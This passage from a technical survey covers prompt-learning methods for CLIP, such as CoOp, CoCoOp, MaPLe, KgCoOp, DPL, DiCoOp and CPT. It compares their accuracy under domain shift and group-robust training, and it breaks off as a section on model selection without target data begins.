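Freezing the model prevents permanent forgetting, because replacing the learned vectors with "a photo of a" restores exactly zero-shot CLIP. The image vectors also stay the same, so the image encoder keeps any distinction it could make before training. The drawback for domain generalisation is that if the encoder places sketched horses far from photographed ones, a text prompt can't bring them together.

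A learned prompt can make a frozen model less accurate than the original, because training moves the text vectors that determine its predictions. One risk is that the prompt adapts to the style of the source images. This affects predictions only if the prompt changes similarity scores more for some classes than for others, since the softmax depends only on differences between classes. For example, coat colour might help to separate horses from dogs in photographs, and a prompt that moved the two text vectors apart along the direction for coat colour would lower the training loss. The change would not help on pencil sketches and could reduce accuracy.

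This kind of problem is hard to spot by inspecting the prompt. Zhou and colleagues searched CLIP's vocabulary for the words closest to the learned vectors. For a set of pet photographs, the matches included "fluffy" and "paw", but most others had no clear connection to pets, and the words made no sense together.

The other risk is that the prompt favours the training classes. To measure this, Zhou and colleagues split the classes of each of the 11 datasets in half, trained on one half and tested on both. With ViT-B/16 and 16 images per class, CoOp raised average accuracy on the training classes from 69.3% to 82.7%, but accuracy on the new classes fell from 74.2% to 63.2%. In *Self-regulating Prompts*, Khattak, Wasim and colleagues (2023) found that as training went on, accuracy kept improving on the training classes but declined on new ones, even though CLIP's weights never changed.

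Most later versions of CoOp try to fix this loss on new classes. In domain generalisation, the source and target domains have the same classes, so the problem doesn't arise in that form. A method that fixes it may also reduce overfitting to a style, because both problems come from fitting the training data too closely, but showing this needs separate evidence.

### A different prompt for each image

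CoCoOp (Conditional Context Optimization), from the 2022 paper by Zhou and colleagues, makes the prompt depend on the image. They blamed CoOp's failure on new classes on its fixed prompt, which training optimises for one particular set of classes. CoCoOp adds a small network h, called the Meta-Net, which takes the image vector v as input and produces a single vector of 512 numbers. CoCoOp adds that vector to each of the M trainable ones:

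$$u_m(x) = u_m + h(v), \qquad m = 1, \dots, M$$

The Meta-Net has two linear layers with a narrow hidden layer of 32 units between them, and training updates it together with the u vectors. With M = 4, CoCoOp has 34,816 trainable parameters, compared with 2,048 for CoOp. To check whether the extra parameters alone explained the improvement, Zhou and colleagues also trained CoOp with 60 vectors, which has nearly as many parameters as CoCoOp. On ImageNet's new classes, CoOp reached 67.9% accuracy with 4 vectors and 65.3% with 60, while CoCoOp reached 70.4%.

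CoCoOp is slow because it encodes one prompt per class for every image, while CoOp encodes one per class for the whole batch. With 1,000 classes and a batch of 32 images, CoCoOp encodes 32,000 prompts instead of 1,000. Zhou and colleagues trained it on one image at a time to save memory.

Under domain shift, an image-dependent prompt could in principle adjust to the style of each image. However, this adjustment is not guaranteed to help with styles that were absent from the Meta-Net's training data.

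### Prompts in the image encoder

Trainable vectors can also go into the image encoder, where they change the image vectors. A Vision Transformer cuts a picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector. *Visual Prompt Tuning* (VPT, 2022) adds trainable vectors to this sequence and freezes the rest of the network. The shallow version adds them only at the first layer. The deep version discards the outputs at the prompt positions after each layer and inserts new trainable vectors before the next. For a ViT-Base with 86 million parameters, using 50 vectors of width 768 at each prompted layer adds 0.04% of the model's parameters in the shallow version and 0.53% in the deep one. The survey *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (2025) describes newer variants that generate these vectors separately for each image, much as CoCoOp does for text.

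Image prompts could bring sketches and photographs of the same animal closer together, which text prompts can't do, but they can also damage good features. *Progressive Visual Prompt Learning with Contrastive Feature Re-formation* (2023) reports that deep VPT is hard to train on models like CLIP and sensitive to its hyperparameters. It suggests this is because each layer learns its prompts independently, which may confuse the direction of training. It adds that starting with random prompt vectors at every layer is likely to disturb the model's output, which increases the risk of forgetting and overfitting.

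MaPLe puts prompts in both encoders. Khattak, Rasheed and colleagues (2022), in *MaPLe*, argued that adapting only one encoder limits how well image and text vectors can match on a new task. Their method trains two vectors at each of the first nine layers of the text encoder. At each of those layers, a trainable linear map F_k turns the text prompt P_k into the image prompt:

$$\tilde{P}_k = F_k(P_k)$$

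The loss can therefore adjust both prompts together. MaPLe still freezes CLIP, but its maps are large. Each one converts 512 numbers into 768, so nine of them have about 3.5 million weights, over 400 times as many as a 16-vector CoOp prompt.

Khattak and colleagues compared MaPLe, which uses linear maps to produce image prompts from text prompts, with training the two sets of prompts independently. The linear maps raised accuracy on new classes from 74.1% to 75.1% and on training classes by only 0.1 points, so most of MaPLe's advantage over CoOp comes from having deep prompts in both encoders. *Integrated Structural Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2025) criticises the design because information passes from the text prompts to the image prompts but not back, although gradients from the image side reach the text prompts during training.

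### Staying close to the hand-written prompt

Another group of methods keeps CoOp's trainable vectors but stops training from moving too far from zero-shot CLIP. Yao, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Visual-Language Prompt Tuning with Knowledge-guided Context Optimization*, found that across the 11 datasets, the further CoOp moved the text vectors from those of the hand-written prompt, the more accuracy it lost on new classes. The largest move was on a set of textures, where accuracy on new classes fell from 59.9% to 47.5%. Their method, KgCoOp, adds a penalty on the distance:

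$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\left\lVert t_c - t_c^{0}\right\rVert^2$$

Here L_CE is the cross-entropy loss, t_c⁰ is the text vector from the hand-written prompt, and λ is 8. The penalty applies to the output of the text encoder, so the u vectors can move freely as long as the text vectors stay close to the t_c⁰ vectors. It adds almost no training time, because the t_c⁰ vectors can be computed in advance.

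On ImageNet, the penalty reduced the average squared distance from 0.18 to 0.006. This still leaves room to learn, because at a squared distance of 0.006 the similarity between an image and a class can change by up to 0.077. That is a large change given CLIP's low temperature. In the first section's example, a change of 0.02 lowered the horse's probability from 0.95 to 0.73.

ProGrad, from *Prompt-aligned Gradient for Prompt Tuning* (2022), instead discards the part of the training gradient that conflicts with a "general" direction derived from the hand-written prompt's predictions. Yao and colleagues object that this throws away useful information about the task. On ImageNet, CoOp with a plain penalty on the size of the prompt vectors beat ProGrad at the middle three of five training-set sizes, by up to 1.5 points, and lost at the smallest and largest, by 0.2 and 0.6 points.

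PromptSRC, the method in *Self-regulating Prompts*, has independent prompts in both encoders and regularises them in three ways:

- It penalises differences between the prompted model and frozen CLIP, in the image vectors, the text vectors and the predicted probabilities.
- It averages the prompts from different stages of training, with weights that follow a Gaussian curve, because early prompts have learned little and late ones are too specialised.
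- It takes the frozen text vectors from an average over many templates, since each class has many training images but only one name.

The table shows each method's accuracy on the training classes and on new classes, in percent, averaged over the 11 datasets. The harmonic mean of accuracies a and b is 2ab/(a + b), so it is low if either accuracy is low. The scores all date from 2022 and 2023.

| Method | Training classes | New classes | Harmonic mean |
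|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 69.3 | 74.2 | 71.7 |
| CoOp, in the CoCoOp paper | 82.7 | 63.2 | 71.7 |
| CoOp, in the KgCoOp paper | 82.6 | 68.0 | 74.6 |
| CoCoOp | 80.5 | 71.7 | 75.8 |
| ProGrad | 82.5 | 70.8 | 76.2 |
| Deep prompts in the image encoder only | 80.2 | 73.4 | 76.7 |
| KgCoOp | 80.7 | 73.6 | 77.0 |
| MaPLe | 82.3 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| PromptSRC | – | – | 80.0 |

The two results for CoOp on new classes differ by almost five points, although both papers describe the same image encoder, prompt length and number of images. KgCoOp's improvement over CoOp is therefore either 5.6 or 10.4 points, depending on which CoOp result is used. Of the methods with a separate score for new classes, only MaPLe beats zero-shot CLIP. CLIP has an unfair advantage here, however, because its developers tuned the hand-written prompts on all the classes in the test data, as Zhou and colleagues point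 out.

### From ImageNet to its variants

The early evidence on domain shift comes from prompts that Zhou and colleagues trained on ImageNet, with 16 photographs for each of the 1,000 classes, and tested without further training on ImageNetV2, ImageNet Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. These test sets cover all or some of the same classes, so they introduce new images but no new classes. The table shows accuracy in percent with ViT-B/16. The results for the linear probe and the 16-vector prompt are from the CoOp paper, those for KgCoOp and ProGrad are from Yao and colleagues, and the rest are from the CoCoOp paper.

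| Method | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | A | R | Mean of the four variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 66.7 | 60.8 | 46.2 | 47.8 | 74.0 | 57.2 |
| Linear probe | 65.9 | 56.3 | 34.8 | 35.7 | 58.4 | 46.3 |
| CoOp, 16 vectors | 71.9 | 64.2 | 46.7 | 48.4 | 74.3 | 58.4 |
| CoOp, 4 vectors | 71.5 | 64.2 | 48.0 | 49.7 | 75.2 | 59.3 |
| CoCoOp | 71.0 | 64.1 | 48.8 | 50.6 | 76.2 | 59.9 |
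| ProGrad | 72.2 | 64.7 | 47.6 | 49.4 | 74.6 | 59.1 |
| KgCoOp | 71.2 | 64.1 | 49.0 | 50.7 | 76.7 | 60.1 |

Every learned prompt beat zero-shot CLIP on every variant. This is better than one would expect from *Learning Domain Invariant Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which states that learned prompts lose a lot of accuracy on new domains. But the gains shrink as the images become less like the training photographs. The 4-vector version of CoOp gained 4.8 points on ImageNet and 3.4 on ImageNetV2, which closely resembles it, but less than two on each of the other three variants.

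Some of these gains turn into losses with other image encoders. Zhou and colleagues tested four encoders on ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R, the two variants that change the picture's style. The 16-vector prompt scored below zero-shot CLIP in five of the eight comparisons, by as much as 1.5 points. The 4-vector prompt did so in only one, by 0.2 points. Zhou and colleagues suggest that shorter prompts transfer better because they have fewer parameters to overfit with.

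The linear probe used the same frozen image vectors as CoOp but did far worse than zero-shot CLIP on the variants, so freezing the image encoder does not by itself explain CoOp's robustness. CoOp's text vectors still have to come from the pretrained text encoder, whereas the probe had to learn half a million weights from 16,000 photographs. A fairer comparison would start the probe from the text vectors of the class names.

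The differences between the learned prompts are small. The CoOp and CoCoOp papers' results for a 4-vector CoOp prompt differ by up to 0.4 points on a single variant, so KgCoOp's 0.2-point lead over CoCoOp means little. The ranking of the methods shows a clearer pattern. Among the learned prompts, ProGrad and the 16-vector prompt have the highest accuracy on ImageNet, the source domain, but the lowest mean accuracy on the variants, and the reverse is true of CoCoOp and KgCoOp. Choosing a prompt by its ImageNet accuracy would therefore have meant choosing one of the less robust ones.

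MaPLe, with its prompts in both encoders, also beat zero-shot CLIP on average over these variants in Oh and colleagues' experiments.

The table's zero-shot CLIP scores use a single template, so the baseline could have been stronger. With ViT-B/16, averaging over several hand-written templates raised zero-shot CLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 66.7% to 68.7%. Zhou and colleagues compared CoOp with this average only on ImageNet itself, where CoOp was still 3.2 points ahead. If averaging helped as much on the variants, it would remove nearly all of the 4-vector prompt's 2.1-point lead there, without any training images.

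These experiments also differ from the multi-domain protocol of PACS and the other DomainBed datasets because they use one source domain and few images per class. Li and colleagues call this setting single-source in their survey of CLIP-based methods. A prompt trained only on photographs has no other style to learn from. The experiments also can't show whether GroupDRO or VREx would help, because GroupDRO focuses on the domain with the highest risk and VREx penalises the variance of risks across domains, and both need more than one domain. Later sections cover CoOp's scores on the multi-domain datasets and prompts trained with domain labels.

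The appendix to the CoCoOp paper tests another kind of shift using DOSCO-2k, a set of seven datasets in which the domains are contexts, such as different surroundings, identified automatically by a network trained to recognise places. Each dataset has 1,600 training images and 400 for choosing the checkpoint. With ViT-B/16, average accuracy on new contexts was 67.2% for zero-shot CLIP, 73.3% for CoOp and 72.7% for CoCoOp. CoOp was also slightly ahead of CoCoOp with two of the other three image encoders, so CoCoOp's advantage on the ImageNet variants did not extend to changes of context.

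## Prompts that use domain information or a group-robust loss

The simplest way to give CLIP information about a domain is to name it in the prompt. *CoDoL* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests this on PACS without any training. Adding the domain after the class name, as in "a photo of a dog sketch", raised accuracy from 90.3% to 93.2%. The 90.3% matches the paper's zero-shot result for the ResNet-50 encoder. ViT-B/16 reaches 95.8% without the domain name, so it has less room to improve.

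The test assumes that the user knows which domain the images come from, that the domain has a name, and that CLIP has learned what images with that name look like. Sketches meet all three conditions. The camera sites in TerraIncognita have names like L46, which describe nothing in the picture, and "LabelMe" in VLCS is only the name of a collection. If a model must work on any new domain, its prompt can't include that domain's name in advance.

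CoDoL, the full method, therefore uses the names of the source domains. Its prompt consists of trainable vectors, the class name and a domain name. For each image, it computes the class probabilities once with each of the m source names and, apart from a constant factor, averages them:

$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{e=1}^{m} P(c \mid x, \text{name}_e)$$

Training minimises the negative log of this probability for the correct class. When sketches are the target domain, the prompts name photographs, paintings and cartoons, so the method never uses the word that helped in the zero-shot test. CoDoL also has a small network that adjusts some of the trainable vectors to each image, much as CoCoOp does.

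On PACS, this network produced nearly all of the improvement over CoOp. With ViT-B/16, accuracy was 97.0% for CoOp, 97.1% for CoDoL without the network and 98.8% for the full method. With ResNet-50, CoDoL without the network scored 92.1%, below the 93.2% from simply writing the domain name into the prompt. On VLCS and OfficeHome, the version without the network beat CoOp by two to three points. The gain on VLCS is odd because its domain names should mean little to CLIP. Part of the lead could come from CoDoL's prompt having 32 trainable vectors, twice CoOp's default, or from the baseline scores, which Zhang and colleagues appear to have taken from earlier papers.

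### Prompts generated from image features

Domain Prompt Learning (DPL) infers the domain from a batch of images, so it doesn't need a name. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Prompt Learning for Efficiently Adapting CLIP to Unseen Domains*, freeze CLIP and train a three-layer network F that turns an image vector into a prompt. For a batch of N images from one domain, with image vectors v_1 to v_N, the prompt is the average output:

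$$u = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} F(v_j)$$

Averaging over the batch should cancel what is particular to each image and keep what the images share, such as pencil lines. DPL places the prompt u in front of every class name and trains F to minimise the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the source domains. At test time, F produces a new prompt from a batch of unlabelled target images, and CLIP uses it to classify those images.

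The table shows accuracy in percent for ViT-B/16, with hyperparameters chosen on source data. The second row gives results for a small neural network classifier trained on frozen CLIP features.

| Method | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 82.3 | 96.1 | 82.3 | 34.1 | 73.7 |
| Classifier on frozen features | 82.6 | 96.9 | 83.2 | 46.5 | 77.3 |
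| ERM, full fine-tuning | 82.7 | 92.9 | 78.1 | 50.2 | 75.9 |
| DPL | 84.3 | 97.3 | 84.2 | 52.6 | 79.6 |
| DPL, half precision | 81.0 | 95.9 | 82.3 | 49.4 | 77.2 |

DPL beat zero-shot CLIP by 5.9 points on average, but more than three-quarters of that gain came from TerraIncognita. The classifier on frozen features achieved 3.6 of the 5.9 points without using any target images before predicting. Zhang and colleagues produced the last row in a second set of runs, at lower numerical precision. In those runs, DPL no longer beat the zero-shot scores in the first row on any dataset except TerraIncognita. Because DPL's average changed by 2.4 points with the numerical precision, one comparison is not enough to support the method.

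These scores also come from an easier setting than strict domain generalisation, because DPL uses other target images as well as the one it is classifying. Its prediction for one sketch therefore depends on which other sketches are in the batch. An image-dependent prompt like CoCoOp's uses only the image being classified, through a function learned entirely from the source domains. Zhang and colleagues accept that DPL can count as test-time adaptation, and they compared it with several such methods using batches of 64 images. DPL had the best average, at 77.2% compared with 75.4% for the runner-up. This advantage requires a batch from a single domain, so someone with one photograph, or a folder of pictures from many cameras, would not get the intended prompt.

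Soft Prompt Generation, a 2024 method, also trains a model to produce prompts. *Zero-Shot Domain Generalization via Domain Prompt Learning* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a generative approach to prompt learning that needs images from the source domains.

### Prompts trained to hide the domain

DiCoOp (Domain-invariant Context Optimization) tries to remove domain information from the prompt. Khoee, Yu and Feldt (2026), in *Domain-Invariant Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, start from the idea that a good prompt should help to recognise the class but not the domain. They process each training image twice. The first time, the prompt vectors precede the class names, as in CoOp, and CLIP predicts the class. The second time, the same vectors precede the names of the source domains, and CLIP predicts the domain. The objective is

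$$L(u) = L_{\text{class}}(u) - \lambda L_{\text{domain}}(u)$$

Both terms are cross-entropy losses, and λ sets the strength of the second. Because of the minus sign, training lowers the class loss but raises the domain loss. A gradient reversal layer does this by leaving the prediction unchanged and multiplying the gradient by −λ during backpropagation. At test time, DiCoOp predicts only the class, so it needs neither a domain name nor additional target images.

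Khoee and colleagues tried three layouts for the 16 vectors. In the shared layout, both losses update all of them. In the other two, the class loss updates one half and the domain loss updates the other, and the layouts differ in which half comes first. The table shows accuracy in percent on mini-DomainNet, a version of DomainNet with four domains and 126 classes, using ViT-B/16 and 16 images per class from each source domain.

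| Method | Clipart | Painting | Sketch | Real | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 83.5 | 80.3 | 76.6 | 88.7 | 82.3 |
| DiCoOp, shared vectors | 83.8 | 81.9 | 78.6 | 89.7 | 83.5 |
| DiCoOp, domain half first | 83.9 | 83.2 | 79.8 | 91.1 | 84.5 |
| DiCoOp, class half first | 84.1 | 82.7 | 80.0 | 91.2 | 84.5 |

The separate layouts gained 2.2 points over CoOp. They also outperformed the shared layout on PACS, where shared vectors were sometimes no better than CoOp. The comparison omits zero-shot CLIP, which matters because the CoOp baseline looks weak. *Latent Domain Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (Li, Khoee and Yu, 2025) reports 84.1% for zero-shot CLIP and 84.4% for CoOp on mini-DomainNet with the same image encoder. The number of training images may differ between the two papers, but DiCoOp's 84.5% barely exceeds both figures.

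Increasing the domain loss also doesn't necessarily hide the domain. With three source domains, a prompt that gives each an equal probability has a loss of ln 3 ≈ 1.10. A prompt that confidently mistakes every photograph for a cartoon, giving the correct domain a probability of 0.01, has a loss of 4.6. Training favours the second prompt, even though its mistakes still distinguish photographs from other images. In the older adversarial method that inspired DiCoOp, a domain classifier learns to identify the domain while the features learn to prevent this, so the classifier would soon learn to correct consistent mistakes. DiCoOp has no trainable equivalent of this classifier. Its image vectors also stay the same, so they contain as much information about the domain as before. The improvement over CoOp may therefore come from something other than domain invariance. For example, the domain loss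 may limit how closely the prompt can fit the classes in the source images.

### Separate prompts for separate domains

Another approach trains a prompt for each source domain and combines the prompts at test time. A sketch might share features with both cartoons and paintings, so a mixture of their prompts could suit it better than a single prompt trained on all the source domains.

Latent Domain Prompt Fusion (LDPF), the method of Li and colleagues, finds the domains by itself instead of using domain labels. The argument is that labels can be ambiguous, for example when the weather in a street scene lies somewhere between sunny and cloudy. Training has these parts:

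- A small network extracts domain features from the frozen image vectors. It trains against a classifier that tries to recover the class from them, so that the features describe style and not content.
- The k-means algorithm sorts these features into three clusters, each with a central point μ_s. The clusters serve as domains.
- Each cluster has its own eight prompt vectors, which learn to classify the images in that cluster.
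- Four more vectors, shared by all clusters, then train on all the images while the cluster-specific vectors stay fixed.

At test time, LDPF compares the new image's domain features z(x) with the centre of each cluster and mixes the text vectors accordingly:

$$\tilde t_c = \sum_s a_s t_c^{(s)}, \qquad a_s = \frac{\exp(\cos(z(x), \mu_s)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(z(x), \mu_j)/\tau)}$$

Here t_c^(s) is the text vector of class c with the prompt for cluster s. The formula uses no image other than the one being classified, so LDPF meets the strict definition of domain generalisation.

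| Method | OfficeHome | mini-DomainNet | PACS | TerraIncognita | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 82.0 | 84.1 | 96.1 | 34.0 | 74.1 |
| CoOp | 83.5 | 84.4 | 96.3 | 47.5 | 77.9 |
| LDPF | 85.1 | 85.8 | 96.8 | 47.7 | 78.9 |

LDPF gained 4.8 points over zero-shot CLIP, but CoOp gained 3.9 without using domain information. The remaining 0.9 points came mainly from OfficeHome and mini-DomainNet.

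On OfficeHome, removing LDPF's cluster-specific vectors lowered accuracy from 85.1% to 84.3%. Replacing the clusters with the dataset's own domain labels gave 84.5%, which supports the idea that human labels aren't the best way to divide images by style. But giving the three prompts equal weight for every image lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 points, which is smaller than the variation of about 0.3 points between runs. On this dataset, LDPF seems to work as an ordinary ensemble, with no measurable gain from matching the mixture to the target image.

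Li and colleagues also calculated how often at least one of the three prompts gave the right answer. This was 3.0 points above LDPF's accuracy on OfficeHome and 12.1 points above it on TerraIncognita. They suggest that on TerraIncognita one prompt may handle infrared night pictures well while the others fail, so averaging suppresses the correct answer. A better rule for choosing prompts could close some of this gap, but probably not all of it. If three classifiers were each right half the time and made independent errors, at least one would be right on 87.5% of images, even if there were no way to tell from the image which one to trust.

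GuiDG, the second method of this type, uses the domain labels and also fine-tunes the image encoder. Li, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance*, first train one prompt per source domain with CLIP frozen. They call these prompts experts. In the second step, they freeze the experts and train the image encoder together with a small attention module, which compares the image vector with each expert's text vectors and gives the experts weights w_1(x) to w_m(x). The loss for an image is

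$$L(x,y) = \sum_{e=1}^{m} w_e(x)\left(-\log P_e(y \mid x)\right)$$

where P_e is the prediction with expert e. The loss falls when the module gives more weight to an expert that is right about the image. At test time, GuiDG adds up the experts' similarity scores with the same weights. Li and colleagues report better results than earlier fine-tuning methods on standard benchmarks and on a new one made from ImageNet and its variants. Since GuiDG also changes the image encoder, its results don't show what separate prompts would achieve on their own.

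GuiDG comes with a theoretical argument for experts. Suppose that the target is a mixture of the source domains, with weight q_e on domain e, and let N be the total number of training images. For a single model f trained on all the domains, the paper proves that with high probability

$$R_{m+1}(f) \le \sum_{e=1}^{m} q_e \hat R_e(f) + C\sqrt{\frac{d_0\log N + \log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

C is a constant, and δ controls the probability that the bound fails. The VC dimension d_0 measures how flexible the model is, and for a neural network it grows with the number of parameters. A flexible model can fit its training data by accident, so its training loss is a worse guide to its true loss. The bound for the experts has the same form, but each expert needs to fit only its own domain, and its penalty depends on its own VC dimension d_e. Write r_e for domain e's share of the training data. The penalty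 for the experts is no worse than for the single model, apart from a term for the rule that combines them, if

$$\sum_{e=1}^{m} q_e\sqrt{\frac{2d_e}{r_e}} \le c\,\sqrt{d_0}$$

with c a little above 1. Each expert learns from less data than the single model, so it has to be smaller to make up for this. For three equally large domains and a dataset the size of PACS, the single model's VC dimension must be about five times that of each expert. Full fine-tuning of CLIP easily exceeds this, since prompts are thousands of times smaller. A single CoOp prompt does not, because it is the same size as an expert. The argument therefore favours several small prompts over one large fine-tuned model, but not over one small prompt.

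The extra term is negligible only if the rule that combines the experts is simple, but GuiDG's second step trains the whole image encoder. Like GroupDRO's guarantee, the theorem holds only for mixtures of the source domains, so it doesn't cover the standard test on PACS.

### Prompts trained without source images

PromptStyler trains without images. It uses the class names and CLIP's text encoder to generate a range of styles. In a phrase such as "a S style of a dog", S stands for a trainable vector, and PromptStyler learns many of these vectors one after another. Its objective encourages the styles to differ from each other while the text still describes the same class. PromptStyler then trains a classifier on the resulting text vectors and applies it to image vectors at test time. Chen and colleagues point out that this classifier stays fixed, so PromptStyler uses no target images before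 predicting.

The design avoids having to choose which source domains to collect, and it can't overfit to their styles. But it assumes that the invented styles include something close to the target, and that a classifier trained on text vectors also works on image vectors. The modality gap between CLIP's image and text vectors makes the second assumption uncertain.

Chen and colleagues address both problems with a method they also call Domain Prompt Learning, or DoP, which is unrelated to DPL. Like PromptStyler, DoP first learns K styles from text alone, but it learns them all together, using two losses. The first pushes the cosine similarity between different styles towards zero. The second makes "a S₁ style photo of a dog" more similar to "a S₁ style photo" than to the matching phrase for any other style, so that each vector captures a style common to all classes. For each test image, DoP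 picks the style whose text vector is closest to the image vector. It then tunes that style on several altered copies of the image, without a label, before predicting the class. Both encoders stay frozen.

This last step makes DoP a form of test-time adaptation, as Chen and colleagues state. Unlike DPL, it works with a single image, but it has to run an optimisation for every prediction. Its scores should be compared with those of other test-time methods, not with those of PromptStyler or CoOp. The table shows what each of these methods requires.

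| Method | Source images | Domain labels for training | Target images used before predicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoDoL | yes | yes | none |
| DPL | yes | yes | an unlabelled batch |
| DiCoOp | yes | yes | none |
| LDPF | yes | no | none |
| GuiDG | yes | yes | none |
| PromptStyler | no | no | none |
| DoP | no | no | the test image, for tuning the prompt |

### Group-robust training of prompts

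CoOp's prompts can also be trained with a loss that protects the worst group. One reason to do so is that plain CoOp can greatly reduce worst-group accuracy. The table shows results with ViT-L/14 from *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025). In the version of MetaShift used here, the task is to tell cats, mostly indoors, from dogs, mostly outdoors. Each cell gives worst-group and average accuracy, in percent.

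| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 43.2 / 84.0 | 82.9 / 85.8 | 90.8 / 96.2 |
| CoOp | 58.4 / 90.8 | 23.9 / 94.4 | 90.8 / 96.6 |
| Prompt trained with GroupDRO | 87.4 / 91.9 | 88.9 / 91.0 | 92.8 / 96.3 |
| Debiased Prompt Tuning | 86.5 / 90.2 | 88.4 / 89.7 | 93.8 / 96.0 |

On CelebA, CoOp raised average accuracy by almost nine points but lowered worst-group accuracy by 59, so a prompt can learn a shortcut even when the encoders are frozen. Because blond men are so rare in the data, a prompt that almost never classifies a man as blond loses little average accuracy. The same thing happened with three other CLIP encoders and with two similar models, BLIP and ALIGN, where worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell by 30 to 54 points. On Waterbirds, CoOp raised worst-group accuracy for four of the six models and lowered it for the other two.

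But the size of the drop depends on the zero-shot baseline. Zhu and colleagues, whose results appear in the GroupDRO section, measured a worst-group accuracy of 27.0% for zero-shot CLIP on CelebA with the same type of encoder. Their figure probably differs because they worded the class prompts differently. CoOp's 23.9% would be only 3.1 points below that baseline. Zero-shot worst-group accuracy is too sensitive to wording to serve as a fixed reference point.

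Debiased Prompt Tuning is a reweighting method that does not need human labels for the groups. It first asks CLIP for them, using prompts such as "a photo of a bird in a forest" and "a photo of a bird on water". Each combination of true class and predicted background is a group. The weight on every example in group g is then proportional to

$$\frac{1}{N_g}\exp\left(\eta\,(1-\bar p_g)\right)$$

where N_g is the number of images in the group and p̄_g is the average probability that the model gives to the correct class. At η = 0, this simply balances the groups. At η = 5, a group with an average probability of 0.4 gets 12 times as much total weight as one with 0.9, before a further step that balances the classes. The method recalculates the weights for each batch and moves the old ones 30% of the way towards the new ones, so that they don't jump around.

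Unlike in GroupDRO, the exponent can't exceed η, which limits how much one difficult group can dominate. Performance was good for η between 5 and 10 and could fall at much larger values.

On Waterbirds, CLIP guessed the background correctly for only 72.0% of images in the group where it did worst. Even so, Debiased Prompt Tuning reached 86.5% worst-group accuracy with these guesses, compared with 87.1% with the true labels. Dividing the images by k-means clustering instead gave 47.8%. CLIP's knowledge of backgrounds is therefore useful here, but only because someone already knew that the background was the problem. Jiang and colleagues note that the method can't correct for a cue that nobody has named, or one that CLIP doesn't recognise. Both problems are likely in an unfamiliar domain. The method can also do worse than the original model. With ALIGN on MetaShift, it scored 84.6% on the worst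 group, compared with 89.2% for zero-shot ALIGN.

Controllable Prompt Tuning (CPT) uses group labels but tries to avoid GroupDRO's focus on the worst group. Phan, Wilson and Lei (2024) argue in *Controllable Prompt Tuning For Balancing Group Distributional Robustness* that a few mislabelled or unusual images can keep one group's loss high and prevent the model from learning the others. At each step, CPT turns the group losses into proportions with a softmax and looks for an update that makes these proportions more equal.

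For the losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1 used in earlier sections, the direction that equalises them fastest puts weights of −0.11, −0.07 and 0.18 on the three gradients. Like a strong VREx penalty, this direction would increase the two lower losses. CPT therefore solves a small linear programme to find non-negative weights that sum to 1 and follow this direction as closely as possible. The programme also requires that the update does not increase the highest loss and is at least as good for every other group as the pure equalising direction. Once the losses are nearly equal, CPT gives every group the same weight.

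The user can also multiply each group's loss by a constant c_g, and CPT then equalises the products. A larger constant leads to a lower loss on that group, which lets the user trade worst-group accuracy for average accuracy. Changing the constants requires training a new prompt, but a prompt takes little compute to train and little space to store.

Phan and colleagues compared losses on Waterbirds while training only a 16-vector text prompt. The cells again show worst-group and average accuracy, in percent.

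| Loss | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/14, higher resolution |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 64.6 / 85.7 | 84.3 / 97.4 |
| GroupDRO | 76.7 / 81.0 | 90.5 / 95.8 |
| CPT, equal constants | 79.8 / 81.8 | 91.9 / 95.6 |
| CPT, larger constants for the big groups | 78.4 / 83.3 | 90.2 / 97.0 |

CPT with equal constants had the highest worst-group accuracy, but it led GroupDRO by only 3.1 and 1.4 points, reported without error bars. With ViT-L/14, the last row is perhaps more useful, since its worst-group accuracy nearly matches GroupDRO's and its average accuracy nearly matches ERM's.

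A prompt trained with ERM reached 84.3% on the worst group here, compared with 58.4% for CoOp in Jiang and colleagues' experiment. The encoder here has a higher resolution and the prompt is longer, and the two papers may also have stopped training at different points. GroupDRO's accuracy is similar in both papers, so its advantage over ordinary prompt training is about 6 points here and 29 in Jiang and colleagues' experiment.

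Phan and colleagues also ran a test closer to domain generalisation, using a version of MetaShift in which the test images show cats and dogs on shelves, a background that never occurs in training. The model was a Vision Transformer with prompts in the image encoder, not CLIP. Worst-group accuracy was 65.0% with ordinary prompt training and 77.0% with CPT, while average accuracy rose by only 1.4 points. Weighting the groups equally throughout, without trying to equalise their losses, already reached 74.7%. On a fully trained ResNet-50, equal weights raised worst-group accuracy only from 62.1% with ERM to 62.8%, while CPT reached 76.9%. GroupDRO scored 66.0% on that network and VREx 60.8%, with standard deviations of about four to six points. A group-robust loss can thus help on a new background, but the shelf images are still photographs of indoor scenes, and a change from photographs to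 sketches is much larger.

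## Tuning the methods and choosing a model without target data

Each of the four methods has settings to choose: α for MixUp, η for GroupDRO, β and the warm-up for VREx, and prompt length for learned prompts. In ordinary machine learning, practitioners try several values and keep the one that gives the best accuracy on a validation set, which consists of labelled examples held back from training. This works because the validation set resembles the test data. In domain generalisation, all the labelled images come from the source domains, so the best setting for photographs, paintings and cartoons may not be the best for sketches.

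Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz treat model selection as part of the learning problem, and at least as hard as fitting the model. In their view, a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters. Many earlier papers gave no such rule, so their authors may have tuned on the target domain. When a method tuned on target data is compared with one that wasn't, readers may credit the method with a gain that came from the tuning.

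### Three selection rules

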